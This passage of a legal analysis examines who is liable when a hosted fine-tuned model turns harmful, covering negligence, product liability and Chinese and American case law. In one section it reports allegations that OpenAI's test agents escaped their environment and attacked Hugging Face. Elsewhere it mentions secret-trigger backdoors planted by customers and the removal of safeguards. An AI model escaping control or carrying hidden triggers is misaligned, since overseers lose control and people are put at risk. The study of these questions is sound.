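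A self-serve fine-tuning job has features of both. It can seem like a technical service performed to a customer's specifications, because the provider's employees may never look at the job. But the job produces a model for one customer's product, using a training method the provider designed and defaults it set. The provider still did the work even though it was automated, just as a carmaker still makes the cars its robots assemble.

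A court would therefore have good reason to find that the provider participated in making the fine-tuned model. It would have less reason to find that the provider participated in designing the publisher's tool, because the publisher decides what doctors see, which warnings appear and whether an editor checks the summaries. If the patient was hurt because the tool cut off the end of a correct summary, the provider should be able to rely on section 5.

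Help from the provider's engineers could change the analysis. Answering a question about file formats and recommending a guide to testing is advice, which wouldn't be enough by itself. But if an engineer studies the publisher's product, chooses the base model, removes some of the data, adjusts the training and rewrites the tool's instructions to suit the new model, the provider has done nearly everything on the Restatement's list.

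The claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies involved a similar distinction. Generic, routine services do not count as substantial assistance. Conway contrasted services open to everyone, like Twitter's, with Google's, which were allegedly tailored to one sophisticated customer. A standard fine-tuning job is closer to a generic service. Aiding and abetting also requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so the claim would fail against most providers unless they had learned from a test or an alert what the customer was doing.

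This part of the rule could discourage providers from working closely with customers. An engineer who works with the publisher might catch the bad batch of data, but that work also makes the provider easier to sue. A provider worried about liability could leave customers with an automated form instead. The rule partly guards against this. According to *The Buck Stops Here*, a supplier may lose its protection if it knows much more about the risks of the combination than the maker of the finished product, or if that maker is clearly ignorant of them. In a case about breast implants, a silicone supplier escaped liability because the implant makers were far better placed to judge the risks. The medical publisher knows more about medicine than the provider does, but much less about what narrow training can do to a model.

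The rule can also decide whether a company that has paid damages can recover the money from the other company. The same article describes a Texas case in which a driver was hurt when a garbage truck rolled over. The truck's maker tried to recover its losses from the maker of the driver's seat but failed, because it had designed the truck and chosen the seat, and nobody had shown that the seat was defective. A publisher that compensates the patient would face the same obstacle if the only fault was in its own data or tool. It would have a better chance if it could show that the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers on subjects the publisher's data didn't cover.

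### Dividing responsibility along the chain

Section 5 determines whether a supplier can be liable, but not its share of the blame. In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), Sciences Po Law School professor Beatriz Botero Arcila draws on the law of parts and raw materials to identify factors for dividing liability among the companies that program, fine-tune and deploy an AI system. These factors apply to the medical publisher and its provider roughly as follows.

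| Botero Arcila's factor | Provider | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Relative expertise | Knows how training can change a model | Knows medicine and its readers |
| Most efficient moment for safety measures | After training and before use | While assembling the file |
| Context of use | May see only text from one account | Knows that doctors will rely on the summaries |
| Foreseeable uses and risks | Broad misalignment, at least since 2025 | Wrong doses and missing side effects |
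| Participation in the harm | Ran the training and generated the answer | Chose the data and released the tool |

For a wrong dose copied from the file, most of the factors favour holding the publisher responsible. It had the expertise to spot the error and the first opportunity to remove it, and it knew what a mistake could do to a patient. For broad misalignment, expertise and timing favour putting more of the loss on the provider, which can develop one test for the problem and use it for every customer. The publisher should still bear some of the loss if it ignored a warning or released the tool without trying it. A customer who set out to make a harmful model should bear nearly all of the loss, unless an ordinary test would have caught the harmful behaviour.

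The factors also help when three companies are involved. If Amazon fine-tunes OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS for a customer, most of the factors favour OpenAI because it takes no part in the fine-tuning. Conway's limit for public technology might also protect OpenAI, though perhaps not completely, because releasing a working model is different from publishing a method, and a court could still regard the released weights as a component. If the weights were themselves defective, OpenAI's absence from the fine-tuning would not be a defence under section 5.

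Botero Arcila also wrote a report for Mozilla (2025), which proposes that companies along the chain share liability where a claimant can show fault, with product or strict liability in some cases. It also proposes easier access to evidence and rules that lighten or shift the burden of proof. Those measures would matter a great deal to the patient, who may need the provider's models and test results to show whether the wrong dose came from the publisher's abstracts or from a model that had become broadly harmful.

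## California v. OpenAI: what is foreseeable and what care is owed

A patient who can't persuade a court that a fine-tuned model is a defective product can still sue for negligence. That claim depends mainly on what harm the provider could foresee and how much care it should have taken to prevent that harm. California raised both issues in a November 2026 suit against OpenAI, although the suit is not about fine-tuning.

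### The suit of 16 November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of its research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Four months later, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes one claim under the state's unfair competition law and another under a statute that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to stop the alleged practices, order OpenAI to return money that people and organisations lost through them, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

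Neither claim is for negligence, so a win for California would not decide how much care OpenAI owes strangers under tort law. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, does include two negligence counts among its ten, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

Much of the complaint would still fit a negligence claim, though so far its claims are only allegations. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, removed safeguards from its models for experiments, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during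 testing.

OpenAI told CNBC, in a statement Smalley quotes, that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That argument could help OpenAI in a negligence case by suggesting that it may have been as careful as its competitors, but OpenAI can hardly call a problem unforeseeable if every major lab has identified it.

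The case concerns OpenAI's own agents in its own tests, so there is no customer to share the blame. But a patient harmed by a fine-tuned model could similarly allege that the provider knew narrow training could make a model malicious and served this one without testing it for malice. The patient's evidence would be weaker than California's, because Bonta can cite dozens of incidents, while the patient has laboratory results and no earlier injuries to cite.

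### Duty to a stranger

American negligence law generally requires anyone whose activity creates a risk of physical injury to take reasonable care, including towards strangers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes ordinary negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, who then has no negligence claim against anybody. An investor who put money into a Ponzi scheme on a fine-tuned financial assistant's advice would probably have no claim either. Ramakrishnan would give developers a duty to guard against AI agents doing things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them. Emergent misalignment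 fits that description unusually well, but the duty is a proposal for courts to adopt, and for now the patient with a physical injury is much better placed to bring a negligence claim than the investor.

Courts sometimes find no duty even when physical harm is foreseeable. Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement's example of car dealers, who don't have to find out whether their customers have valid driving licences. A provider could describe fine-tuning as the same sort of ordinary commerce. But a provider does more than a car dealer, because it modifies the model to the customer's instructions and then runs it for them.

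Another of Ramakrishnan's examples is closer to the medical publisher. A developer gives a university a copy of its model's weights, the university carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. He thinks the university may properly be liable, but not the developer, unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. A hosted provider can't fully rely on this example, because the university had its own copy of the weights. Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers should never be held responsible for harmful modifications, but doesn't try to say exactly when they should be.

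Other pending cases may clarify what AI companies owe to strangers. The first claim in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is negligent entrustment, the theory Judge Fuchsberg favoured in *Robinson*. The plaintiff says OpenAI knew that a ChatGPT user who was stalking her was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Entrustment would suit a fine-tuning case in which the provider had already caught the customer trying to build a harmful model, but it would help little against a provider whose customer seemed respectable.

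### The kind of harm and its exact path

A provider can be liable for an accident without having foreseen its details. Courts usually ask whether the conduct was careless because it risked that general kind of injury. An adult who hands a child a loaded gun is liable if it goes off and hurts someone, even through an unlikely series of events. The adult generally isn't liable if the child drops the gun on someone's toe, because the risk of a shooting is what made handing it over careless.

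So to establish foreseeability, the patient would probably have to show only that a provider could have foreseen that a fine-tuned model can give dangerous advice outside the customer's task and that people may act on it. The patient wouldn't have to show that anyone could have predicted this dose, from this model, in answer to this doctor. Described in those general terms, the harm was foreseeable to OpenAI by June 2025 at the latest, and to the other large providers by January 2026.

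The lawyers would argue about how broadly to describe the harm. Suppose the injury happened in late 2024. OpenAI knew by then from Qi's experiments that fine-tuning could weaken refusals, but it had no comparable warning that a model might start giving dangerous advice that nobody asked for. The patient's lawyer would call both problems harmful output from a fine-tuned model, while OpenAI's lawyer would call them different faults.

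Given the risks known in 2024, reasonable care might have meant sending the fine-tuned model some dangerous requests and checking that it refused. A model like Betley's would usually have passed this test. The patient's claim would then probably fail on causation, even if the court accepted the broader description of the harm.

Ramakrishnan points out that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that these services run on, have so many possible uses that a developer can't easily foresee how others will modify or misuse them. That is a good reason not to blame a provider for every customer's mistake. It is a weaker reason when the provider hosts the fine-tuning, because the provider has both the training file and the finished model before anybody uses it.

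Customers can be better at foreseeing other risks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests that a business that modifies a model may find the risks easier to foresee when its changes are specific to one field. The medical publisher, for example, might more easily foresee a wrong dose carried over from its abstracts than a change in the model's answers about household chemicals.

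### When the customer's conduct ends the provider's responsibility

A careless provider can still argue that the customer's conduct was a superseding cause. This argument is most promising when the customer was malicious, because courts are more willing to excuse an earlier actor when someone else later commits a deliberate crime. They make an exception when the risk of that crime was the reason to take care. A landlord who leaves the front door's lock broken can't escape liability just because the intruder was a criminal. Microsoft says it introduced its checks partly to stop bad actors from removing a model's safeguards, so it would struggle to argue that such a customer was unforeseeable.

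How well the customer hid the plan matters too. A provider that trains a model on ten openly harmful examples and never checks the result has probably been careless. But if the customer trained the model to misbehave only when a secret word appears, a reasonable test might find nothing. The claim would then fail because the provider had taken enough care, and the court wouldn't need to consider superseding cause.

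Ordinary carelessness by the customer seldom ends the provider's responsibility. Businesses often fail to check their data, and a provider that serves thousands of them should expect this. If the publisher trained on unchecked abstracts and the provider skipped a sensible test, a jury could hold both responsible and divide the fault. But if the publisher discovered that its model was recommending lethal doses and sold the tool anyway, that recklessness might be extraordinary enough to relieve the provider of responsibility, unless the provider had seen the same results and kept serving the model.

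The publisher may have bought a file that looked clean, trained on it as the provider invites customers to do, and tested the summaries carefully. In that case, the provider can't blame an extraordinary act by the customer, but it isn't automatically liable either. If a reasonable test would have missed the fault, neither business was negligent, and the patient gets nothing under negligence law. Strict liability exists partly to avoid that outcome.

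Ramakrishnan notes that a California law stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, so neither company could avoid liability there by blaming the model.

### Proving causation with two models

The first step in proving causation is to show that fine-tuning caused the dangerous answer. Suppose an expert asks the original model and the fine-tuned model the doctor's question 1,000 times each, using the same template as the publisher's tool. The fine-tuned model recommends a dangerous dose 60 times and the original twice.

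If *f* is the rate for the fine-tuned model and *o* the rate for the original, the share of dangerous answers attributable to fine-tuning is

(*f* − *o*) / *f* = (60 − 2) / 60, or about 97%.

A civil claimant generally has to prove that something is more likely than not, so the share of dangerous answers attributable to the fine-tuning must be above 50%. This means the fine-tuned model must give the dangerous answer more than twice as often as the original. If the original had given it 40 times, the share would be only 33%, and the patient would need other evidence.

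The calculation assumes that fine-tuning added dangerous answers and didn't prevent any that the original model would have given. The expert also has to recreate the conditions of the real exchange, including any instructions and documents that the publisher's tool sent with the question. In Dubiński's experiments, a change of format brought out many more bad answers, so a careless comparison could badly mislead a court.

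This evidence doesn't settle who was at fault, because it took both the publisher's file and the provider's training to produce the dangerous model. More experiments could help. The expert could ask the provider to train the original model again, once without the suspect batch of abstracts and once on the complete file with a smaller learning rate. A safe model from the first run would give the patient evidence against the publisher, and a safe model from the second would give the patient evidence against the provider. If both runs produce safe models, a jury could use both results to divide the fault.

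Outsiders will need OpenAI's help to run the comparison on its fine-tunes of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 once it retires them in January 2027. A patient's lawyer should therefore ask the provider early to preserve both models, the training file, the settings and any stored answers. The lawyer would still need ordinary medical evidence that the doctor relied on the answer and that the dose caused the injury.

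### What a $70 precaution has to prevent

Whether a provider should have tested the model depends partly on what the test costs and what it prevents. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A precaution is due when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of taking it, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. A safety test won't catch every harmful model, so the right-hand side also needs *c*, the share of the harm that the test would prevent:

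*B* < *c* × *P* × *L*.

In an example with invented figures, a test costs $50 for each fine-tuning job. It also blocks some harmless models, and the resulting delays and lost business average $20 a job, so the total burden is $70. Without the test, one job in 10,000 leads to $2 million in harm, so the expected harm is $200 a job. The test prevents 40% of that harm, or $80 a job. Since the $70 burden is less than the $80 of harm prevented, reasonable care requires the test.

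The margin is only $10, and a modest change in any one assumption reverses the result.

| Assumption | Figure used | Test no longer required if the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | $50 a job | above $60 |
| Cost of wrongly blocked jobs | $20 a job | above $30 |
| Chance of serious harm | 1 in 10,000 jobs | below about 1 in 11,400 |
| Size of the harm | $2 million | below $1.75 million |
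| Share of harm the test catches | 40% | below 35% |

Nobody has published good estimates for most of these figures. The chance of serious harm is the most uncertain, and could easily be ten times higher or lower than in the example. Juries don't usually do this calculation, since judges tend to ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done. But the formula is useful for identifying the evidence that matters, such as how many harmful models a proposed test would have caught.

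An average also hides large differences between jobs. A model that can only label emails as spam or not spam is unlikely to injure anyone. If medical tools cause serious harm once in 1,000 jobs, the same test prevents $800 of expected harm per job, far more than its $70 cost. A provider might therefore give every model a brief test and save a longer one for tools that advise people about health, money or legal trouble.

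The same reasoning applies to data screening. Suppose screening costs $15 a job, including the cost of wrongly blocked files, and would prevent 10% of the harm, worth $20. It would be justified if it were the only precaution. But if the model test already catches half of what screening would find, screening prevents only another 5% of the harm, worth $10, which is less than it costs. On these figures, the provider should test its models but not screen the files.

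Real screening may do better or worse than that, depending on the customer. For emergent misalignment, model testing is a better candidate for a legal requirement than screening, because a content filter would miss a file like Betley's. Screening is still worth adding where it costs little.

In the main example, the test catches an average of 40% of the harmful models. A provider that skipped it was careless, but the patient will have difficulty showing that the test would have caught the model that harmed them, because the average suggests it would probably have missed any particular model. If the model still exists, the patient can have an expert run the omitted test on it instead of relying on the average.

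### Arguments over a duty to test

The main argument for putting the duty on the provider is that it handles so many fine-tuning jobs. If a good test costs $5 million to develop, a provider with 100,000 jobs pays $50 for each, while a publisher that developed its own would pay the full $5 million to check one model. The provider can also learn from failures across all its customers, and because it controls release, it can act on a bad result without persuading anyone else. Williams and colleagues add that a business may disable a model's safety features without realising it, and may lack the access needed to find or fix the problem.

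A duty to test would also build on what companies already do. Williams and colleagues report that many developers say they monitor how customers use their models and restrict some modifications. Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but courts can demand more. In a 1932 case about tugboats that had gone to sea without working radios, Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have unduly lagged in adopting new devices.

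One argument against the duty is that customers' data are often private. A hospital may not want a provider's staff to read its patients' records, and Williams and colleagues worry that duties to monitor customers could lead to widespread surveillance, including long storage of chat logs. Privacy is a stronger objection to screening by people than to testing, because the provider must already hold the file to train on it and can test the finished model without any employee reading the records. Long-term monitoring of users' conversations is harder to defend, and a provider that tests thoroughly before release has less need of it.

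False alarms do harm, and the $20 in the example may be too low. If a test blocks a summariser that would have helped thousands of doctors, their patients lose out too. After a failed test, the provider can reduce this harm by repeating the test, trying a short round of training on good examples, or letting the customer appeal to a person. Outright refusal makes more sense when the model fails repeatedly or gives an answer that could kill someone.

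The provider may also object that it doesn't know what the customer will do with the model. This is a fair defence if the complaint is that a summary left out a side effect, because judging that omission requires knowledge of medicine and of the publisher's readers. It is less convincing if the model recommends violence or fraud, which would be wrong in almost any business. The provider could ask the customer what the tool is for and who will use it, though a malicious customer would lie.

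Williams and colleagues are also concerned that developers might respond to such duties by forbidding modifications altogether, which would hurt small businesses and strengthen the largest AI companies. A duty of reasonable care gives developers less reason to do this than a duty to guarantee safety would, because a provider that has tested sensibly isn't liable for harms its tests miss. But juries make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive even for the side that wins, so some providers might still decide not to offer fine-tuning.

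The case for some duty to test looks stronger than the case against, at least for a large provider whose customers build tools that give advice. Requiring any particular test is harder to justify, because the published research hasn't established how well each one would work on real customers' models.

### Liability for voluntary checks

A court might decide that providers have no general duty to test fine-tuned models. But OpenAI and Microsoft do test them, and someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, under a doctrine called negligent undertaking. Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a company that takes on a service it should recognise as necessary to protect third parties may be liable for physical harm caused by its carelessness if that carelessness increased the risk, the company took over a duty that another business owed them,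 or someone's reliance on the service led to the harm.

The patient's best argument is that the publisher relied on the evaluation. A publisher that sees its model pass a "safety evaluation" may reasonably conclude that somebody has checked for malicious answers and skip that check itself. The publisher's reliance can be enough, even if the patient never knew about the evaluation. It is harder to argue that the evaluation increased the risk, because a weak test usually doesn't do so compared with no test. OpenAI and Microsoft also haven't clearly taken over the publisher's duty, since both tell customers to run their own evaluations.

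*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, already uses the theory against an AI company, listing negligent undertaking after claims for defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition. The claim may not succeed, and a case about a fine-tune would depend on what the provider had told its customers about the test. California makes a similar claim about OpenAI's assurances, alleging that the company misled the public about how strictly it controlled its experiments.

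A provider would do better to keep testing and describe the test's limits accurately, for instance by telling customers that a pass covers 13 categories of harmful content and does not rule out lies or wrong advice. If it stopped testing to reduce its legal risk, and courts also recognised a general duty, it would be liable for having done nothing.

### Liability can discourage companies from looking

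Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, against the many scholars who prefer strict liability. He argues that negligence is flexible enough to cover cases that product liability may miss, such as custom releases and stolen models. It also accounts for benefits that the developer doesn't get paid for. If a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, strict liability would make the developer pay even if the tool saves many other patients, and the developer might then withdraw it. Under negligence, the developer would be liable only if offering the tool in that form was unreasonable.

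He accepts that injured people may find carelessness expensive to prove, and proposes what he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine. A claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help the patient if a summariser recommended poison. The doctrine would be harder to apply with two defendants, because the malfunction alone doesn't show whether the publisher or the provider was careless. A court could reasonably infer that the provider was careless when the model misbehaves on subjects outside the customer's data, and that the publisher was careless when the model repeats an error from the publisher's file.

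Ramakrishnan also warns that any form of tort liability can discourage AI companies from investigating and disclosing risks. For example, OpenAI's 2025 research on emergent misalignment helped people understand the problem, but it also gave claimants a date after which the company can't plead ignorance. A provider that never investigated would not have created that evidence. Developing a better test likewise creates records that claimants could use, showing which models nearly failed it.

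Negligence law partly corrects for this, because courts consider what a reasonable company would have known, including from published research. But this works only after somebody has done the research, and outsiders can't easily study the internal activity of closed models. In the California suit, Bonta uses OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control as evidence against it, and also criticises the company for refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the next company to keep fewer records, although a judge could disapprove of that too.

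Ramakrishnan proposes regulation before any harm occurs, with public bodies or neutral experts who can make sure that companies investigate risks properly. For fine-tuning, that could mean outside auditors who run their own tests on a sample of customers' models and publish the error rates. The provider would then have less to gain from not looking for risks.

### Three ways to regulate modified models

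Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford compare three policies for "downstream developers", their term for anyone who modifies a model that somebody else built, which would include the medical publisher. They write mainly about Europe and Britain, and about larger dangers than a single wrong dose, but the choice of policy is much the same here.

| Policy | What it could require | Main advantage | Main weakness |
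|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate the business that modifies the model | Registration, testing, incident reports | Regulators can act directly against a risky modification | Covers a very large and varied group, many of them small |
| Regulate the original developer | Testing for harmful modifications, monitoring, limits on fine-tuning, vetting of customers | Fewer companies to supervise | Developers can't predict every modification, and may ban too many |
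| Add no new regulation | Clearer tort law or voluntary guidance | Keeps regulation narrow, and tort law can deal with unforeseen risks | May not give businesses enough reason to prevent harm |

The first policy would be hard to enforce. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, though not all of them would have fine-tuned a model. Tort law also has problems, because it develops slowly and the injured person knows far less than the companies about how a model works.

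Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance first, then rules for the original developers that also cover modifications. They would regulate businesses that modify models only if harm continued. The rules would apply to a business that had modified an already regulated model and had either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had another reason to think the risk might be unacceptable. That business would have to register and show either that the modified model was safe enough or that it had dealt with the danger.

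Those rules would clearly cover the malicious customer but usually not an innocent publisher, which wouldn't know that training had changed anything except the summaries. Liability for emergent misalignment would therefore have to come mostly from the rules on original developers, and the developer rules would need to cover hosts like Amazon that fine-tune other companies' models.

Even voluntary government guidance could affect a lawsuit because, as Williams and colleagues note, courts might use it to decide what reasonable care required. If official guidance told hosts to test every fine-tuned model outside the customer's task, a provider that had ignored it would struggle to justify the omission to a jury, and the patient would no longer need to supply hypothetical figures for the Hand formula.

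## The Ultraman ruling: a platform that hosted users' fine-tunes

A provider sued over a harmful fine-tune could argue that it only hosted what its customer had made. A Chinese platform made this argument in 2024 about small models its users had trained to draw Ultraman, the hero of a Japanese science fiction franchise, and lost. The case was about copyright, but the platform did nearly everything a provider of hosted fine-tuning does. American law is more lenient towards businesses whose customers do wrong, though a provider that generates the harmful answers itself may not be fully protected.

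### Training and sharing Ultraman models

Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology owned the platform, whose name Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices' *News Release* (2025) translates as Tentacle AI. The platform adapted open-source image models and let users fine-tune them with LoRA, the method Microsoft also uses. According to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, a user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted some settings and trained a small add-on model, which the user could then publish. Anyone else could combine the add-on with a base model, type a prompt and get new pictures that closely resembled Ultraman. The platform showed some of these pictures and add-ons on its homepage, under "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

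The rights holder, Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development, sued in February 2024 for copyright infringement and unfair competition. It asked for RMB 300,000 (about $42,000) and the removal of all Ultraman material. The platform replied that users had supplied every training picture and that it qualified for the "safe harbour" Chinese law gives to hosts of other people's content.

On 25 September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributory infringement, which means helping somebody else infringe. The court found that the platform should have known what its users were doing and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. It found no direct infringement, because nothing showed that the platform and its users had supplied the infringing works together. The court awarded RMB 30,000 (about $4,200), including costs, and ordered the platform to delete the infringing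 pictures and add-ons. It refused to order the deletion of everything related to Ultraman, since some uses, such as study, were lawful.

The rights holder appealed, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment, again rejecting the unfair competition claim. Most accounts, including Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Intellectual Property 2026*, date the appeal ruling to 30 December 2024, but Song and Wang date it to 20 December.

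### How the court judged the platform's care

According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, which summarises the court's announcement, the judges first considered the platform's business model. The platform dealt directly with users, collected membership fees and rewarded people for publishing add-ons, so the court expected it to know more about how people used the service than the developer of an open-source base model would.

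The court also considered how obvious the infringement was. Ultraman is famous and his picture was on the add-ons' covers, so the platform could have spotted the infringement by looking at its own homepage.

Predictability also mattered to the court. It accepted that a platform normally can't tell what an image model will draw, but the Ultraman add-ons reproduced the character reliably, and any user could apply them repeatedly. The platform should therefore have foreseen more infringing pictures.

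Finally, the court considered what the platform had done to prevent infringement. Its terms said that it would not review users' uploads. According to Hogan Lovells, the evidence also did not clearly show a complaints channel in an obvious place. After the rights holder sued, the platform blocked some content and began checking for intellectual property problems, which the court took as proof that the platform could have acted earlier. American judges generally don't admit evidence of later precautions to prove negligence, because that would discourage defendants from fixing things. They may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant denies that it was.

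The court did not require the platform to inspect users' training pictures in advance. CMS reports that the court favoured a lenient standard for the data and the training, and a stricter one for what the model produces and how people use it. The court was addressing copyright, but applying the same division to a text fine-tune would favour testing the model over screening the data.

A Shanghai court reached a different result on similar facts in November 2025. A user named Li had trained and published an add-on that drew Medusa, a character from the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. Li had to pay RMB 50,000, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), but the platform owed nothing. According to a summary of the case, *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, this was because the platform had warned users about infringement,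 run a complaints and review system, removed the infringing models promptly, updated its screening and forwarded the rights holder's notices. Both platforms had trained and hosted a user's infringing model, and the clearest difference between them was how they dealt with infringement.

In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held another platform directly liable because its system drew Ultraman in response to users' prompts, as Li and colleagues explain. Ma and colleagues therefore seem to overstate slightly when they describe a consensus among Chinese courts that platforms aren't directly liable for what their users generate. A provider whose computers generate every answer can't be sure that Chinese courts will always treat it as only assisting its users.

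### From a cartoon hero to a wrong dose

The Ultraman platform supplied the base model, trained it on a customer's file, kept the result, ran it on request and earned money from the service. Microsoft does the same for the medical publisher. The platform also argued that the customer chose the data, which is the most natural defence for a provider, but the court did not accept this as a complete answer.

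An Ultraman add-on, however, did exactly what its user had trained it to do, so the case most resembles that of a customer who wants a harmful model. Emergent misalignment is a side effect that an honest customer neither wants nor expects. It is also much harder to see, because a malicious summariser has no cover picture, most of its answers may look normal, and providers don't usually display customers' fine-tunes on their homepages. The provider therefore has a much stronger defence than the platform had that the harm was neither obvious nor predictable.

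The possible injury is also far worse, which normally calls for more care. The Hangzhou Internet Court touched on this in a December 2025 case described in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). A man named Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. The chatbot then promised him RMB 100,000 if the information was wrong. He sued for RMB 9,999 and lost.

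The court held that generative AI is a service, so Liang had to prove fault and could not rely on strict product liability. It added that providers have stricter duties to review toxic, harmful or illegal content, and must meet higher technical standards in fields such as healthcare and counselling. A patient suing in Hangzhou would have to show carelessness, but could argue for a high standard of care. That standard would most clearly apply to the publisher, which chose to sell a medical tool. It could also apply to the provider, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover companies that offer a model through a programming interface.

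### Aiding a wrongdoer in American law

American courts are more reluctant to hold a business liable for helping a customer do wrong. The leading modern decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017, an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub killed 39 people, and a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting it. The family alleged that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise funds on their platforms, and that the companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS posts.

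The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrongdoing. The companies had treated ISIS like their billions of other users, and their algorithms matched any content with anyone likely to view it. Failing to remove ISIS was not enough to make them liable. Otherwise, Thomas reasoned, a phone company would be liable for any crime that it knew its customers were arranging by phone and failed to stop.

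A fine-tuning provider does more for its customer than Twitter did for ISIS, because it builds the harmful tool and then operates it. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, and more of one can make up for less of the other. Even so, the claim should fail if nothing has alerted the provider to a malicious customer.

The Court left room for exceptions, such as a business that provides a routine service in an unusual way, or one that sells something so dangerous that selling it to a terrorist group amounts to aiding a foreseeable attack. Thomas cited a drug distributor that had mailed morphine to an illicit operation in far larger amounts than normal. A provider that waived its safety test for a customer it knew to be building a fraud tool would be in a similar position.

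*Taamneh* gives a provider little protection when the customer is honest, because the patient would be suing over the provider's own failure to test the model, not accusing it of joining in the publisher's wrongdoing. Thomas noted that the family's claims might have been stronger if they had identified a separate tort duty to remove ISIS's content. He left open whether such a duty sometimes exists.

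The Court was just as strict about copyright in Cox v. Sony, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally, and a jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Court threw out the award. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory infringement now requires intent, which a claimant can prove only by showing that the business induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Continuing to serve a known infringer is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other theories of liability, including aiding and abetting.

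Under this rule, the Hangzhou court's finding that the platform should have known about the infringement would not establish contributory infringement in the United States. A claimant there would have to argue that the platform encouraged infringement by recommending Ultraman add-ons on its homepage and rewarding users for publishing models. The claimant could also allege vicarious liability, which applies when a business profits directly from infringement that it could supervise. Cox avoided vicarious liability because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever subscribers did online. A provider that charges for each answer is at greater risk, though the claimant would still have to link the fees to the infringement.

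Cox is a copyright decision, so it doesn't govern the patient's claim. It is also a weak analogy for a provider that might cite it to argue that it sold a general service and can't be responsible for every user. Cox carried files that other people had made, while a fine-tuning provider generates the harmful text. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to help AI companies when their users infringe copyright, but says the main beneficiaries are companies that don't infringe copyright themselves.

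### Whose words a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most claims over content that somebody else provided. If it covered fine-tuned models, it could defeat the patient's claim against the provider before a court considered negligence. A service loses this protection if it helped create or develop the content. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the law, said in 2023 that it would therefore be no defence for content that ChatGPT creates.

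No court has settled the question, but two rulings from March 2026 show where courts may draw the line. Both concerned Facebook advertisements for a scam involving Chinese penny stocks. Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that Meta lost its Section 230 defence in Bouck because its generative AI had allegedly helped write the advertisements. Meta kept the defence in Suddeth, where the claimants had complained about the algorithms that spread the advertisements. The Bouck claimants still lost because federal securities law overrode their claims.

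According to Crowell & Moring, a court had earlier let X keep its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI only to moderate posts. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in a lawsuit over its chatbots, though it had reason to want immunity.

A provider would have its best argument if the model copied a wrong dose from the publisher's abstracts, since the publisher supplied that information. Even then, the model generated the sentence the doctor read. The argument is much weaker for emergent misalignment, because the dangerous answer wasn't in anyone's files.

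### When someone reports a harmful fine-tune

Suppose a doctor notifies the provider that the publisher's tool has recommended a lethal dose, and includes the question and the answer. The effect of this notice depends on which legal claim is brought.

| Claim against the provider | Before the report | After a specific, credible report |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory infringement, China | Possible if it should have known | Likely if it doesn't act promptly |
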